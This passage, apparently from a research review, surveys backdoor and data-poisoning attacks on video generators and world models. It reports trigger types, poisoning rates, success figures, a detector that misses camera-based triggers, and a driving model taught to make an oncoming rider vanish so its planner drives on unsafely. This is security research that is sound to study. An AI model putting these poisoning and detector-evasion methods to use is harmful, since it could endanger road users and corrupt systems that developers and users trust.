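| Camera movements and a word together | 84.7% | 81.2% |
| Camera movements, a word and an image change together | 80.4% | 73.2% |

The result for a trigger word contrasts sharply with *BadVideo*, in which text triggers succeeded in 92.2 to 94.0 per cent of cases on Wan2.1 itself. The two attacks differ in almost everything except the underlying transformer. Astra depends heavily on earlier frames and actions, and its prompt is optional, so a word may have less influence. The models in the main *BadVideo* experiments also saw 200 poisoned clips up to 200 times each, while Astra saw 37 or 38 poisoned clips at most 15 times. Generators that share a transformer can evidently be easy or hard to attack through the prompt, depending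 on their other inputs and how the attacker trains them.

T2IShield, a detector for backdoored prompts, flagged 85.9 per cent of samples with a trigger word but only 50 per cent of those with the camera trigger, which is not part of the prompt.

Ordinary videos became much worse, with their Fréchet Video Distance rising from 345.7 to 759.1. Wu, Wang and colleagues still describe the model's usefulness as preserved, because most rival attacks did at least as much damage. The score for the trigger word was almost the same, at 758.1, which suggests that fine-tuning on so few clips did much of the harm. A version fine-tuned on 100 clean clips would settle this, but the paper doesn't make clear whether its benign model was trained that way. *BadAction* tested only poisoning ratios between 30 and 40 per cent, so its results don't show what a small amount of poison would do.

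### Planted clips in a driving model

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, who adds clips to the data a developer uses to fine-tune a driving model. The model, VaViM, predicts the next frames from a car's front camera. A separate planner uses VaViM's internal representation of the future to choose the car's path.

Each training example has four frames that the model sees and four that it must predict. Shuai and colleagues poisoned some examples by inserting an oncoming delivery rider in distinctive clothing into the first four frames and leaving the other four unchanged, so the frames to predict are real footage of a road without the rider. The model learns that such a rider disappears, much as an image generator learns from a caption that doesn't match its picture.

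Shuai and colleagues trained with the standard loss. The attack counted as successful if the rider was missing from all four predicted frames.

| Fine-tuning data | Rider disappears | Planner drives on unsafely | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The planner trained only on correct paths, so its errors came from the video model. Shuai and colleagues measured the planned path and did not simulate collisions. Poisoning did not worsen predictions for ordinary scenes. The Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, was 29.5 with clean data and 22.8 with 5 per cent poison.

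The paper doesn't state how many test clips these percentages are based on, and its appendix lists only 14 and 28 triggered validation clips for the two poisoned settings. Even samples that small would be enough to show that planting the clips has an effect (86.2 against 18.8 per cent), but not that doubling their number adds to it (92.5 against 86.2 per cent).

Similar objects also triggered the backdoor. At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, a rider in another colour disappeared in 34.2 per cent of tests and a bicycle in the trigger colour in 39.9 per cent. For comparison, the original rider disappeared in 18.8 per cent of tests with the clean model, but the paper gives no clean rate for the other two objects. When the trigger was visible in only some of the first four frames, the attack's success rate fell from 92.5 to 78.4 per cent.

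*BadDreamer* is the closest of the video experiments to a test of planted data alone, but Shuai and colleagues fixed the proportion of poisoned clips the model saw in each pass, which came to 853 or 1,707 clips. In a real case, an outsider would have to get that many clips into the dataset and past any checks.

The VaViM result also provides little evidence about rectified flow or diffusion transformers. VaViM compresses video into tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words, and it has neither a denoiser nor captions. The general point about frequencies in training data still applies, because a next-token loss also teaches a model to reproduce the proportions in its data. If riders dressed like the trigger hardly ever appear in clean clips, nearly all the model's examples of them are poisoned.

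*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) considers a supplier who makes faint changes to recordings of robots at work. A developer feeds these recordings to an existing video model to generate more training material for a robot. The changes make the model generate dangerous demonstrations or faulty predictions, from which the robot then learns. The video model's weights stay the same, so this attack poisons the robot's training and not the generator's. Still, vague prompts were easier to override than specific ones, which fits the idea that attackers benefit from whatever a prompt leaves open.

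### Explicit video and planted captions

No preprint up to October 2026 appears to report poisoning Wan, CogVideoX or HunyuanVideo (another large open video model) with sexual or gory clips. *BadVideo* tested Wan and CogVideoX with other targets. There seem to be no published poisoning experiments of any kind on HunyuanVideo.

No one appears to have tested planted data alone on a text-to-video model, either. The simplest attack on image generators, in which Wu, Yu and colleagues made a model draw memes when prompted with an ordinary word, has no published video version. All three video backdoors need a trigger, so they don't show what happens when false captions compete with correct ones for the same prompt.

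*BadVideo* allows a limited inference about planted data. Its attacker used an ordinary fine-tuning procedure, so a developer who trained on the same 1,000 clips and captions for equally long should end up with the same backdoor. A large company would probably train under very different conditions. In a collection of 100,000 clips, the 200 poisoned ones would make up 0.2 per cent. All the captions with the trigger would still belong to poisoned clips, but in a single pass the model would train on each of those clips once instead of up to 200 times. Replacing the captions with machine-written ones might also remove the trigger before training.

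Explicit targets add further uncertainty. Developers may have filtered such content out of the original training data, so the model would have to learn more from the poisoned clips. The result could also depend on whether the target adds to the scene or replaces the requested subject. An explicit picture on a screen in the background would be an addition, like the targets in *BadVideo*. None of the text-to-video experiments tried a replacement, such as an explicit clip in response to a prompt for a dog.
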